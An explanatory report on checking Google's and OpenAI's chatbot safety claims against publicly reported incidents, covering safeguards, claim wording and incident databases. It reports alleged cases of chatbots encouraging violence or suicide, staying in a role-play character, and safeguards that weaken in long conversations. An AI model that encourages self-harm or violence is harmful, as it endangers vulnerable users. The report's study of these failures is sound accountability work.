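# Checking chatbot developers' safety claims against publicly reported incidents

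## How chatbot safeguards work and what counts as an incident

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language, and their developers make public claims about how safe they are. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google writes that Gemini is "designed to not encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm". Google was responding to a wrongful-death suit that Fortune (2026) reported in March. In the suit, a father alleges that conversations with Gemini sent his son out armed to intercept a truck and, days later, drove him to suicide. News readers have no direct way to tell who is right, because only the company and whoever can open the user's account can see the conversations.

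A safety design claim is a developer's public statement about what its chatbot is built, trained or monitored to do. Google's sentence is a behaviour claim, because it concerns what the chatbot tells users. Other statements are process claims, which concern what the company does, such as detecting dangerous conversations, having staff read them, or reporting a user to the police. The evidence that can test a claim depends largely on which part of the product the claim describes.

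### The safeguards a message meets

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm. A commercial chatbot layers several, so that one may catch what another misses. OpenAI has described most of its safeguards in public posts, but other companies' chatbots may work differently.

The first safeguard is the model's training. Developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program predicts text well, then train it further on examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still answering factual, historical or educational questions without operational detail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) dates the training against giving self-harm instructions to early 2023. It also describes a newer method, "safe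 completions", under which the model may give a partial or high-level answer where it might once have refused outright. Anyone scoring replies therefore has to judge many that are neither full answers nor outright refusals. Training gives the model a tendency to reply in these ways, rather than a set of rules that it consults before answering.

System instructions are text that a developer places ahead of the user's first message, and the model processes them as part of the conversation. They can set a persona, a tone or a list of subjects to avoid. A firm that builds an app on another company's model can write its own instructions, which is one reason the same model may behave differently in two products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes safety policies, written as plain-language prompts, that OpenAI offers to outside developers. The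 policies cover subjects including graphic violence and violent role-play, and OpenAI cautions that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

Classifiers are separate programs that score text for content such as self-harm. OpenAI runs them on the chatbot's replies and blocks any reply that scores high enough, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. It also runs automated detection on users' messages and behaviour to flag accounts that may be breaking its rules. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that some content had slipped through, usually because the classifier had scored it as less severe than it was. Lowering the threshold would catch more of this content but would probably also block more harmless conversations. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be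 able to automatically end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

Crisis messages refer users to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or an online directory elsewhere. OpenAI says this logic is "built into model behavior". The model has therefore learned to produce the hotline number, and it can fail to do so for the same reasons it can fail to refuse a request. The number's presence is also weak evidence that the rest of the reply is safe.

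According to OpenAI, human review begins after an exchange is flagged. Trained staff consider the exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. They may never see a conversation that the automated systems miss.

If reviewers find a serious enough violation, the company can ban the user. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access. The company says it also looks for a banned person's other accounts and hears appeals.

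The last step is referral, in which the company reports the user to the police or another authority. OpenAI does this only when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company published that total without saying which countries were involved, how many arrests followed or how many users the cases came from.

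| Safeguard | What the user can observe | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The replies | Training examples, unpublished test results |
| System instructions | Usually only their effects | The text, and each change to it |
| Classifiers | A blocked reply or an ended chat | Scores, thresholds, silent flags |
| Crisis messages | The message, when it appears | How often it failed to appear for others |
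| Human review | Nothing, unless action follows | Whether anyone read the chat, and what they decided |
| Account ban | The loss of access | The file behind the decision |
| Referral | Often nothing until the police act | The cases that staff considered and did not refer |

A transcript is good evidence about the top rows of this table but poor evidence about the bottom rows. If a user writes something alarming and gets an ordinary answer, the transcript would look the same whether no classifier flagged the message or one did and a reviewer later dismissed the flag. The public sees even less than the user, since OpenAI says most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user.

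### Why the same chatbot refuses once and complies the next time

People who retype a reported message into a chatbot often get a different answer from the one in the news, which does not necessarily mean that anyone lied.

Part of the reason is chance. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, at each step computing probabilities for the possible next pieces and picking one more or less at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how this affects refusals by giving 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying temperatures and random seeds. Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got replies with different labels. Most of these prompts had only a few replies that differed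 from the rest, but for 7% to 12% of all prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the conversations at issue here. When Larsen examined one model more closely, its responses varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and barely varied for self-harm prompts. However, the test included only 15 self-harm prompts. Each was a single blunt request of a kind people in crisis rarely write, and the model was tested without its other safeguards.

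If a chatbot gives a bad reply to a message one time in twenty, a single retest will miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten retests will all miss it about 60% of the time. A company that repeats the message once and gets a refusal has therefore shown very little, and a journalist who gets one bad reply has shown that it can happen, but not how often.

The length of a conversation can affect how well a chatbot's safeguards work, because the model bases each response on the conversation so far. The same sentence is therefore a different input at message 300 than at message 3. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its training. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive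 conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These results come from internal tests, and the post does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot calculate how often the updated model still fails.

Two people can also send identical messages and get different replies because of what the system has stored or inferred about them. The same post describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. A request that looks harmless by itself may get a guarded answer on an account with such a note and an ordinary one on a new account, which is what outside testers normally use. OpenAI also applies stronger safeguards when its system estimates that a user is under 18.

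Role-play is harder to classify. In a story, a threat is a line of dialogue, and a model playing a character tends to stay in character. Parties to lawsuits dispute whether that excuses a reply. In the Gavalas case, the two sides could be describing the same conversations. The father's lawyers allege, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". A Google spokesperson told reporters, according to Enterprise AI World, that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play.

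A chatbot can change while its name stays the same. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and by May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI has also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer, so the model a user picked may not be the one that answered. Companies announce major releases, but they can change a classifier threshold or reword a system instruction without telling users. A test of ChatGPT today is therefore weak evidence about a conversation from the summer of 2025, whether the safeguards work or fail in the test.

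### Incident, near miss and hazard

Organisations that track AI failures disagree on what to count. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that sets many shared definitions in technology policy. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The listed harms include injury and damage to health, including psychological damage, and a death makes the incident a serious one. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, where harm almost happened.

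The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reports about harm from AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An accusation with a public source is enough, and the editors do not rule on whether it is true. The database separately classifies dangers that have not yet produced an event as "issues".

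In their guide, an event is *near* harm only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. One of their examples is a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, that is usually not near harm, because the safeguard is built into the system. By the same rule, a chatbot's dangerous reply would be a near miss if a friend stepped in, but not if a classifier blocked the reply. An arrest after a company's referral is harder to categorize, because the referral is one of the company's own safeguards but the police are independent of the company.

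If a researcher obtains a dangerous reply in a test and nobody acts on it, the database would normally count it as an issue, and the OECD could count it as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, lists how far a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The broader definition, under which an incident is an event in which an AI system is alleged to have caused or contributed to harm or near harm, is more useful for checking developers' claims. Most public cases start as allegations, and many remain allegations for years.

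### Separating the words, the breach and the harm

People arguing about these cases tend to confuse three questions: whether the chatbot produced the words, whether producing them was inconsistent with the developer's safety claim, and whether the words caused the harm.

Checking whether a chatbot produced the words attributed to it requires a record of both sides of the exchange. Rijo recounts the case of a Brazilian man whom police arrested after OpenAI passed on information about him. His lawyer, who denies his guilt, argues that investigators received only what the man had typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. Such a record may reveal a good deal about the user, but it doesn't show what the chatbot said.

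Whether a chatbot's reply breached a developer's claim depends on the exact wording of the claim. A reply can assist (give usable help with a harmful act), encourage (urge it) or discourage (argue against it). A single reply may do more than one of these, such as giving a hotline number followed by information the user should not have been given, so a coder has to mark each separately. A reply that neither urges self-harm nor argues against it is consistent with Google's statement that Gemini is designed not to suggest self-harm, but it falls short of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT acknowledges the person's feelings and steers them toward help.

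Establishing causation requires much more evidence. Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's output or omission. They apply it only to decide whether an event belongs in the database, and they warn that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible. A firm answer would need evidence about the person's health, circumstances and other influences, most of which chat logs don't contain. The answer can also differ from the answers to the other two questions. For example, a user may die by suicide after a chatbot has argued against it for weeks, and the developer's claim about the chatbot's behaviour would still hold. That claim would fail if the chatbot urged a user to commit violence, even if the user ignored it.

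Checking a behaviour claim therefore requires a record of the conversation and the exact wording of the claim, but it need not establish what caused any harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) take this approach to counting chatbot failures. They consider conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and count those per year in which the system encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. Their search of the AI Incident Database for 2025 found twelve matching entries. Three were reports of safety tests, in which the reply was a failure whether or not anybody came to harm.

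## What developers claim and what would show a claim false

What evidence could show a developer's safety design claim false depends on how the claim is phrased. Some claims describe what the company meant to build, while others describe how well the product works or what staff do about a dangerous conversation. A single authentic transcript can refute some of these claims but is almost irrelevant to others.

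### Five kinds of claim

Google says Gemini is "designed to not encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm." This claim describes what Google intended. If Gemini urged a user to kill himself, Google could answer that the design had failed on that occasion, and the claim would still be true.

Evidence against such a claim has to concern how the chatbot was designed. Internal documents might show that engineers never trained the model for these conversations, or that managers kept a feature after learning that it led the model to encourage self-harm. According to IBTimes UK's *Gemini AI Controversy Deepens as Chatbot Exchange Surfaces in Man's Death* (2026), the lawyers in the Gavalas case make a similar argument, alleging that Google deliberately programmed Gemini to stay in character so as to "maximise engagement through emotional dependency". Even if a court accepted that, Google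 could reply that it had designed for both engagement and safety and got the balance wrong. Very frequent failures would also be some evidence, since at some point "we designed it not to" stops being believable, but nobody has established how frequent they would have to be.

In April 2026 OpenAI announced a "zero-tolerance policy for using our tools to assist in committing violence". This is a rule about what users do, though a quick reader may take it as a promise that ChatGPT never assists. If ChatGPT helped someone plan an attack and OpenAI then banned that person, the company would have followed its policy. Evidence that OpenAI knew someone had used an account for violence and left it open would count against the claim.

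Some absolute rules do cover the model. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the long rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". One authentic transcript can show that a model broke this rule. But a rule is not a factual claim, so a breach proves OpenAI wrong only if OpenAI has also claimed that its models follow the rule. OpenAI has been careful not to claim this. In the same version, it admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes nearly the same words from the company's announcement of the October 2026 revision.

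Claims about performance concern results, so results can refute them. After the Gavalas suit, Google wrote that its models "generally perform well in these types of challenging conversations", but "generally" has no agreed value. If 100,000 people a week told a chatbot they were suicidal and it handled 99% of those conversations well, most readers would accept "generally", even though 1,000 people a week would get a bad reply. Google and a critic could agree on every number and still disagree about the claim.

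A measured percentage avoids that problem but has others. OpenAI's claim of a 50% improvement in safe responses, in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, would be in doubt if someone reran the same test and got a much smaller gain, or found the test conversations in the training data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples. The company charts compliance with each section of the Spec across successive models. It believes the rising scores reflect real progress, but concedes that a small part of the rise comes from grading older models against newer rules. Both claims are about test conversations, so a terrible reply to a real user would not contradict either of them.

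Process claims describe what the company itself does. OpenAI writes that when an automated system flags an account or conversation, "it is assessed in context by trained personnel". A single flagged conversation that no person assessed would show this claim false, although only OpenAI's records could reveal one. OpenAI also writes that it takes action "when we detect" someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. Failing to detect a dangerous user would not show this claim false, because it covers only users OpenAI has detected.

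Claims about a specific conversation are the easiest to check. Google writes that Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". IBTimes UK reports that the lawsuit alleges Gemini triggered no protective measures and gave no helpline details. Unless the two sides are describing different parts of the conversation, one of them is wrong, and anyone with the full log could check which.

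### Making a claim testable

A statement of intent can be shown false only after someone adds an outcome that specifies what the product will do, how often, and for whom. Six additions are usually enough to make the statement testable.

1. Name the product as well as the model behind it, and the version of each. Rules have versions too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a new model in July 2026 and a revision of the Model Spec on August 18, and OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29. Anyone who judges a June conversation by the October text may be applying a rule that did not yet exist.
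2. Name the users. OpenAI has described safeguards that guide the model to take extra care over self-harm and dangerous activities with people who give an age under 18 when they sign up. A 15-year-old who lied about her age falls outside that claim, but she would fall inside a claim about "teenagers".
3. Describe the forbidden behaviour closely enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree. OpenAI sets itself a similar standard for the Spec, whose rules should let a second reader recognise an answer as "clearly inside or outside the lines".
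4. State the tolerated failure rate, and what it is a rate of. One bad reply in 10,000 replies is a much worse record than one in 10,000 conversations, because a long conversation contains hundreds of replies.
5. Fix the period, preferably before it begins, so that neither side can pick a good or bad month afterwards.
6. Name the record that would settle the matter, who draws the sample from it and who scores it.

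If a claim allows no failures, one authentic transcript of a failure refutes it. If it allows some, testing it requires counting failures. For example, if a company promises no more than one failure in 10,000 relevant conversations, a chatbot failing at exactly that rate would produce about ten failures in a random sample of 100,000. It would produce 16 or more about 5% of the time by chance. One failure in that sample, however severe, would therefore be no evidence against the company's claim, while 25 would be strong evidence against it.

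### Google's sentence and the Gemini guidelines

Google's sentence about Gemini covers only two of the six, both incompletely. It names a product but not the version, and it doesn't define the behaviour it mentions.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* give much of the missing detail about how Gemini should behave. Gemini "should not generate outputs that encourage or enable dangerous activities", and Google's first example is instructions for suicide and other forms of self-harm. A separate rule covers incitement, including calls to attack, injure or kill people. The guidelines are broader than the sentence about the lawsuit, which covers encouraging and suggesting but not enabling. If a user asked for instructions and Gemini supplied them in a neutral tone, Google might argue that the reply neither encouraged nor suggested anything, but the reply would still break the guidelines.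 Neither text requires Gemini to argue against self-harm. The nearest thing to such a requirement is Google's remark that its safeguards "are designed to guide users to professional support", which again describes only what the design is intended to do.

Google hedges its rules in the sentences around them. It writes that "we aspire to have Gemini avoid" these outputs and, on a companion page, that Gemini "aims to align" with the guidelines. In the guidelines themselves, Google warns that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", especially when prompts are challenging. Any transcript is consistent with these sentences, because "sometimes" allows for bad replies. A testable claim would need a number in place of that word.

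The other gap is how to account for context. When Google evaluates an output, it considers several factors, including whether the use is educational, documentary, artistic or scientific. This is reasonable, since novelists write about suicide and historians write about massacres. But a tester has to decide in advance how to treat a role-play in which the user has stopped regarding the story as fiction, which is almost exactly what Google and the Gavalas family disagree about. A tester who chose a rule only after reading the transcript could reach either verdict.

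Google could restate its claim so that evidence could show it false. For example, it could claim that during the first half of 2027, at most one in 10,000 conversations with the Gemini app's default model in which an adult mentions their own suicidal thoughts will contain a reply that urges suicide, presents it as a good choice or gives instructions for it, even inside a story. This rate is invented, and Google would have to choose its own. Someone outside Google would draw the sample from all stored conversations, because a sample of flagged ones would leave out whatever the classifiers missed. Two clinicians would score it without seeing each other's scores.

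### OpenAI's April statement and the Model Spec

OpenAI's statement of April 2026 is longer and mixes hedges with commitments, sometimes within a paragraph. On violence, OpenAI writes that "we work to train our models to refuse" when a user seeks help that could "meaningfully" enable it. "We work to" makes this a claim about effort, and "meaningfully" leaves room to argue that a given answer added little. On self-harm, OpenAI writes that "our goal is to avoid facilitating harmful acts". It also hedges on bans, writing that "we aim to immediately revoke access" once it has determined that a user committed a bannable offence.

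OpenAI's next sentence on self-harm states without qualification that ChatGPT "surfaces localized crisis resources", encourages people to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. Taken literally, this claim would be false if even one user in distress got none of this in a conversation. OpenAI is nearly as firm about the police, writing that once a case meets the threshold for referral, "we notify law enforcement". However, it calls its referral criteria "flexible", because a user may never spell out a target, means and time. That flexibility is probably sensible, but an outsider who found a case OpenAI hadn't reported would have trouble proving that it met the criteria.

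Except on crisis resources, OpenAI hedges most about what the model writes, which users can check. It makes its firmest commitments about review and referral, where the evidence stays inside the company. This may not be deliberate, since a company controls its staff's procedures far better than a model's replies and can honestly promise more about those procedures.

Unlike the April statement, the Model Spec describes fairly exactly what counts as a failure. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI defines forbidden help with illicit acts as guidance, instructions, actionable steps or improvements to a user's plan, and it grades sample replies. When a user says they want to shoot someone but asks for nothing, the best reply suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional. A bare refusal is a minor issue, and an offer to help the user get a gun is a violation. OpenAI also marks it as a violation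 when a reply declines to do a calculation for a weapon and then provides the same calculation under a harmless description. This example is useful for scoring the many real replies that refuse and comply at once. The same calculation is acceptable if the user has shown no intention of building anything, so a scorer needs the earlier messages as well as the reply.

In that version, the rules on self-harm and illicit acts are both "root" rules, which neither users nor outside app developers can switch off. They therefore still apply when a user requests role-play, though a scorer would have to decide whether a character's line encouraged the actual user. OpenAI also extends the self-harm rule to indirect hints when the context strongly suggests that the user is in danger.

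In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases that value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. But he thought that OpenAI now put less emphasis on physical harm when explaining what root rules are for. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. If he is right, the new Spec will help testers least with the replies that are hardest to score.

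The Spec is more useful as evidence because OpenAI says how far in advance it usually writes it, "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present". A model may therefore break a new rule because its training has not caught up. The rule against encouraging self-harm was in the October 2025 text, so by the spring of 2026 this delay no longer explained violations, at least by new models. OpenAI lists three other causes, though a failure with any of them is still a failure: training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can never cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

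To make its claim about violence testable, OpenAI could use the Spec's definition of help, and would then need to specify a rate, a period and a sample, as Google would for its claim. The claim about human review needs only a deadline. If OpenAI said "Trained staff will assess every conversation flagged for violence within 24 hours", a single late entry in the review queue could refute it.

### How the companies compare

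| Subject | Google on Gemini | OpenAI on ChatGPT and its models |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | "should not generate outputs that incite violence" (Google) | "We work to train our models to refuse" requests that could enable it (OpenAI) |
| Self-harm | Should not encourage or enable it, or give instructions (Google) | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (OpenAI, 2025 version) |
| Pointing people to help | Safeguards "designed to guide users" there (Google) | "surfaces localized crisis resources" (OpenAI) |
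| Fiction and role-play | Artistic context counts in the evaluation (Google) | Users cannot override root rules (OpenAI, 2025 version) |
| Admitted shortfall | "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines" (Google) | Models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin) |
| Tolerated failure rate | None given | None given |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has instead relied on a claim about how its models were trained. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes the company as writing that its models "were trained with a focus on being helpful, honest, and harmless". No reply from Claude could refute this, because it describes the training and not the model's behavior. Anthropic also trains its models against a written "constitution" of principles. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue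 with OpenAI's rules of action. Two scorers will probably agree more often on whether a reply contains instructions than on whether it shows good character, so claims about character need more work before anyone can test them.

### The case for hedged wording

Google defends its hedges by saying that language models are probabilistic and that people can use them in limitless ways. Nobody can check all the replies in advance. The argument is hard to dispute at the scale of these products, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur regularly in a product with hundreds of millions of users. A flat promise that ChatGPT never encourages self-harm would soon be false, so it is more honest to write "We work to train". *SpecEval* supports this view, reporting significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour.

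But chance only explains why a company cannot promise zero failures, not why it gives no failure rate, since rates are the normal way to describe things that happen by chance. The company may be withholding a rate because of privacy and public relations, which are real obstacles but have little to do with how language models work. Measuring a rate requires people to read some very private conversations. Publishing a tolerated rate means announcing how many bad replies to suicidal people the company is prepared to accept, while a competitor that publishes nothing looks no worse.

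OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and argues that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If critics treated every line as a guarantee, companies would probably write vaguer rules or keep them private, and testers would lose their best definitions of failure. That is a good reason to read the Spec as a rulebook, but a company that wants it read that way cannot also offer it as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

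The word "encourage" is harder to define. OpenAI asks its models to affirm a user's emotional experience, so taking someone's despair seriously is what the company wants, but agreeing that death is the answer is forbidden. Many replies fall between the two, and careful readers will disagree about them. A tester can have scorers mark doubtful replies separately, then count failures with and without them. If the clear failures alone exceed the tolerated rate, the claim is false however the doubtful replies are classified. If only the larger count exceeds it, the result depends on the definition of "encourage", which the company should have settled before making the claim.

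## How incident databases collect and sort reports

Public incident databases are the obvious place to look for a list of a chatbot's failures. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors fill by hand, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects reports automatically from news around the world. Their builders wanted to document the harms AI can do, not to check one company's safety claims.

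Mengesha and colleagues describe how reports reach an incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. An editor or a program then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. For chatbot conversations, the early steps are the hardest. If a chatbot encourages a man to hurt himself and he just closes the app, probably nobody else will ever see the reply, but if he dies and his family can open his account, the case may reach the database.

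### From a news story to an entry

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea partly to a catalogue of software vulnerabilities that gives each flaw one permanent identifier. Each AI incident likewise gets a number, and editors file every report about it under that number.

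The reports come from contributors. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 123 named people sent 4,932, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the link, though a few run keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press.

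An editor then decides whether the report describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one, or counts only as an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, created the issue category after a backlog built up in the review queue. They also introduced "variants", events with much the same causes, harms and system as an incident already in the database. This category ought to suit chatbot incidents, since thousands of users could get nearly the same bad reply.

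Published totals go out of date quickly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports as of March 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents a few months later, and by mid-November the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page was number 1828. This number is an identifier rather than a count, but the true total is probably not far below it.

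Nearly every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the system implicated. Codes for the type of harm or the cause of the failure are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack them. One set of codes comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, two annotators classify each incident independently and colleagues review the result. The page still includes a request for readers to report mistakes.

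The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains. It adds labels and charts but no new incidents, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a separate collection with a broader scope. It usually dates its records only by year.

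The OECD monitor uses software to collect and sort reports, which contributors and editors do at other databases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the reports come from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. A language model labels each cluster an incident, a hazard or neither, then writes a short summary and a justification for the label. The OECD changed its detection method in November 2024, according to its *Event Registry data page*, so trends that span that month may partly reflect the change.

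This method produces many more entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026, and by early December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. But few people would call all of these events. Five of the nine entries dated December 2 record warnings. One is Elon Musk's warning that AI could end humanity, which the software filed under the harm type "Physical (death)". The OECD is fairly open about this, calling the monitor an automated tracker of "media discourse". Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the entries as patterns of press coverage.

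### Two records of one shooting

In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months after OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account without telling the police. The table compares the OECD's entry on the case, *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting Prompts Calls for AI Safety*, with the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1375*.

| | OECD entry | AI Incident Database entry |
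|---|---|---|
| Author of the summary | A language model | A human editor |
| Company's response | None | OpenAI's letter to a Canadian minister, and its later apology |
| Code for the harm or risk | "Physical (death)" | "Governance failure", which a machine assigned |
| System | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and OpenAI's language models |
| Model version | Missing | Missing |
| Conversation log | Missing | Missing |
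| Safeguards | Officials' criticism that OpenAI did not alert the police | Automatic flag, human review, ban, no referral |

The OECD entry is nearly useless for checking a claim about safety design. It reports that the shooter used ChatGPT to "elaborate violent scenarios", but not whether ChatGPT assisted, encouraged or discouraged the shooter. The software's justification for the label is also inconsistent, describing ChatGPT's use first as "directly linked to the harm" and two sentences later as having "indirectly led" to it.

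The human editor did better on process claims. The entry's title is about OpenAI's decision not to alert the police, and according to a note, the editor included the case because of how OpenAI flagged and escalated the chats. Someone checking whether OpenAI's staff review flagged conversations could at least start with this entry, although the account of the review relies mainly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

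Even this entry can mislead researchers. It is dated February 10, 2026, the day of the shooting, but a Mother Jones article filed under it dates OpenAI's internal alarm about the chats to June 2025. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model between those dates, so anyone who used the incident date to identify the model would pick the wrong one. The entry's 45 reports also include a journalist's account of simulating the planning of a mass shooting with ChatGPT. The account is reasonable background, but a researcher searching the entry for ChatGPT's replies could easily mistake the journalist's for the ones the shooter received.

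### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Researchers can make up for sparse database entries by recoding the original reports. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* for incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. They took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each report had to involve AI materially and contain enough detail to code both a harm and a failure.

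Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one code for harm to the individual child, one for harm to the wider population, and one for the "failure mode", the mechanism closest to the harm. After a pilot, two team members coded the incidents independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Firm conclusions conventionally require more than 0.80, so the team calls its findings on failure modes provisional.

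The most common harms to individual children concerned dignity and identity (475 incidents), mostly sexualised images, followed by psychological harm (409 incidents, including 69 of self-harm). When sorted by failure mode, 779 incidents (59%) concerned how organisations deploy and govern AI products, 297 concerned misuse, 196 concerned faulty model behaviour, and 59 concerned privacy and data handling.

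The researchers conclude that benchmarks, which score a model's replies to fixed test prompts, cannot predict most of the harms that reach the public. One of their examples is a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI companion. They argue that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply is unsafe, so a test that scores replies one at a time could pass them all. In another example, students in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a safeguard that depends on recognising a vulnerable user could not have protected them.

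The argument about long conversations is convincing, and it fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. The counts are weaker support because they depend heavily on what the coders called a model failure. When Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the team treated this primarily as a violation of "contextual norms" rather than a model defect. Another coder could reasonably say that the model had failed to follow the rules for minors. Relying on news reports probably also favors the "contextual norms" label, since a journalist can see that a child was using the product but not that a classifier scored a message too low. The team also didn't check how any of these systems had scored on a benchmark, so the paper argues the "safe by benchmark" half of its title without measuring it.

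Two more practical problems make the codes hard to use for checking developers' claims. The team did not code which company made or deployed the system, so nobody can use the codes to compare Google with OpenAI. The harm codes also don't match what companies promise. The coders put the Character.AI death under physical harm because they went by the outcome, while a chatbot's suggestion that a teenager kill his parents is an example of harm to "autonomy". Someone checking whether chatbots encourage violence or self-harm would have to search at least three categories.

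### What the counts leave out and count twice

The best measurements of duplication come from Mengesha and colleagues, who searched both databases for American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the OECD monitor, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The eight entries for 2024 were reduced to one case.

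Much of the duplication arises because the OECD's software works in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the others may start a new entry. Lawsuits, rulings and anniversaries nearly always come later than that. Tumbler Ridge has at least one more entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026), which the software created in September from coverage of 37 lawsuits. That entry gives eight dead and the other gives nine, probably because only one of them includes the shooter, so a program adding up deaths across the monitor would count 17 for this one shooting.

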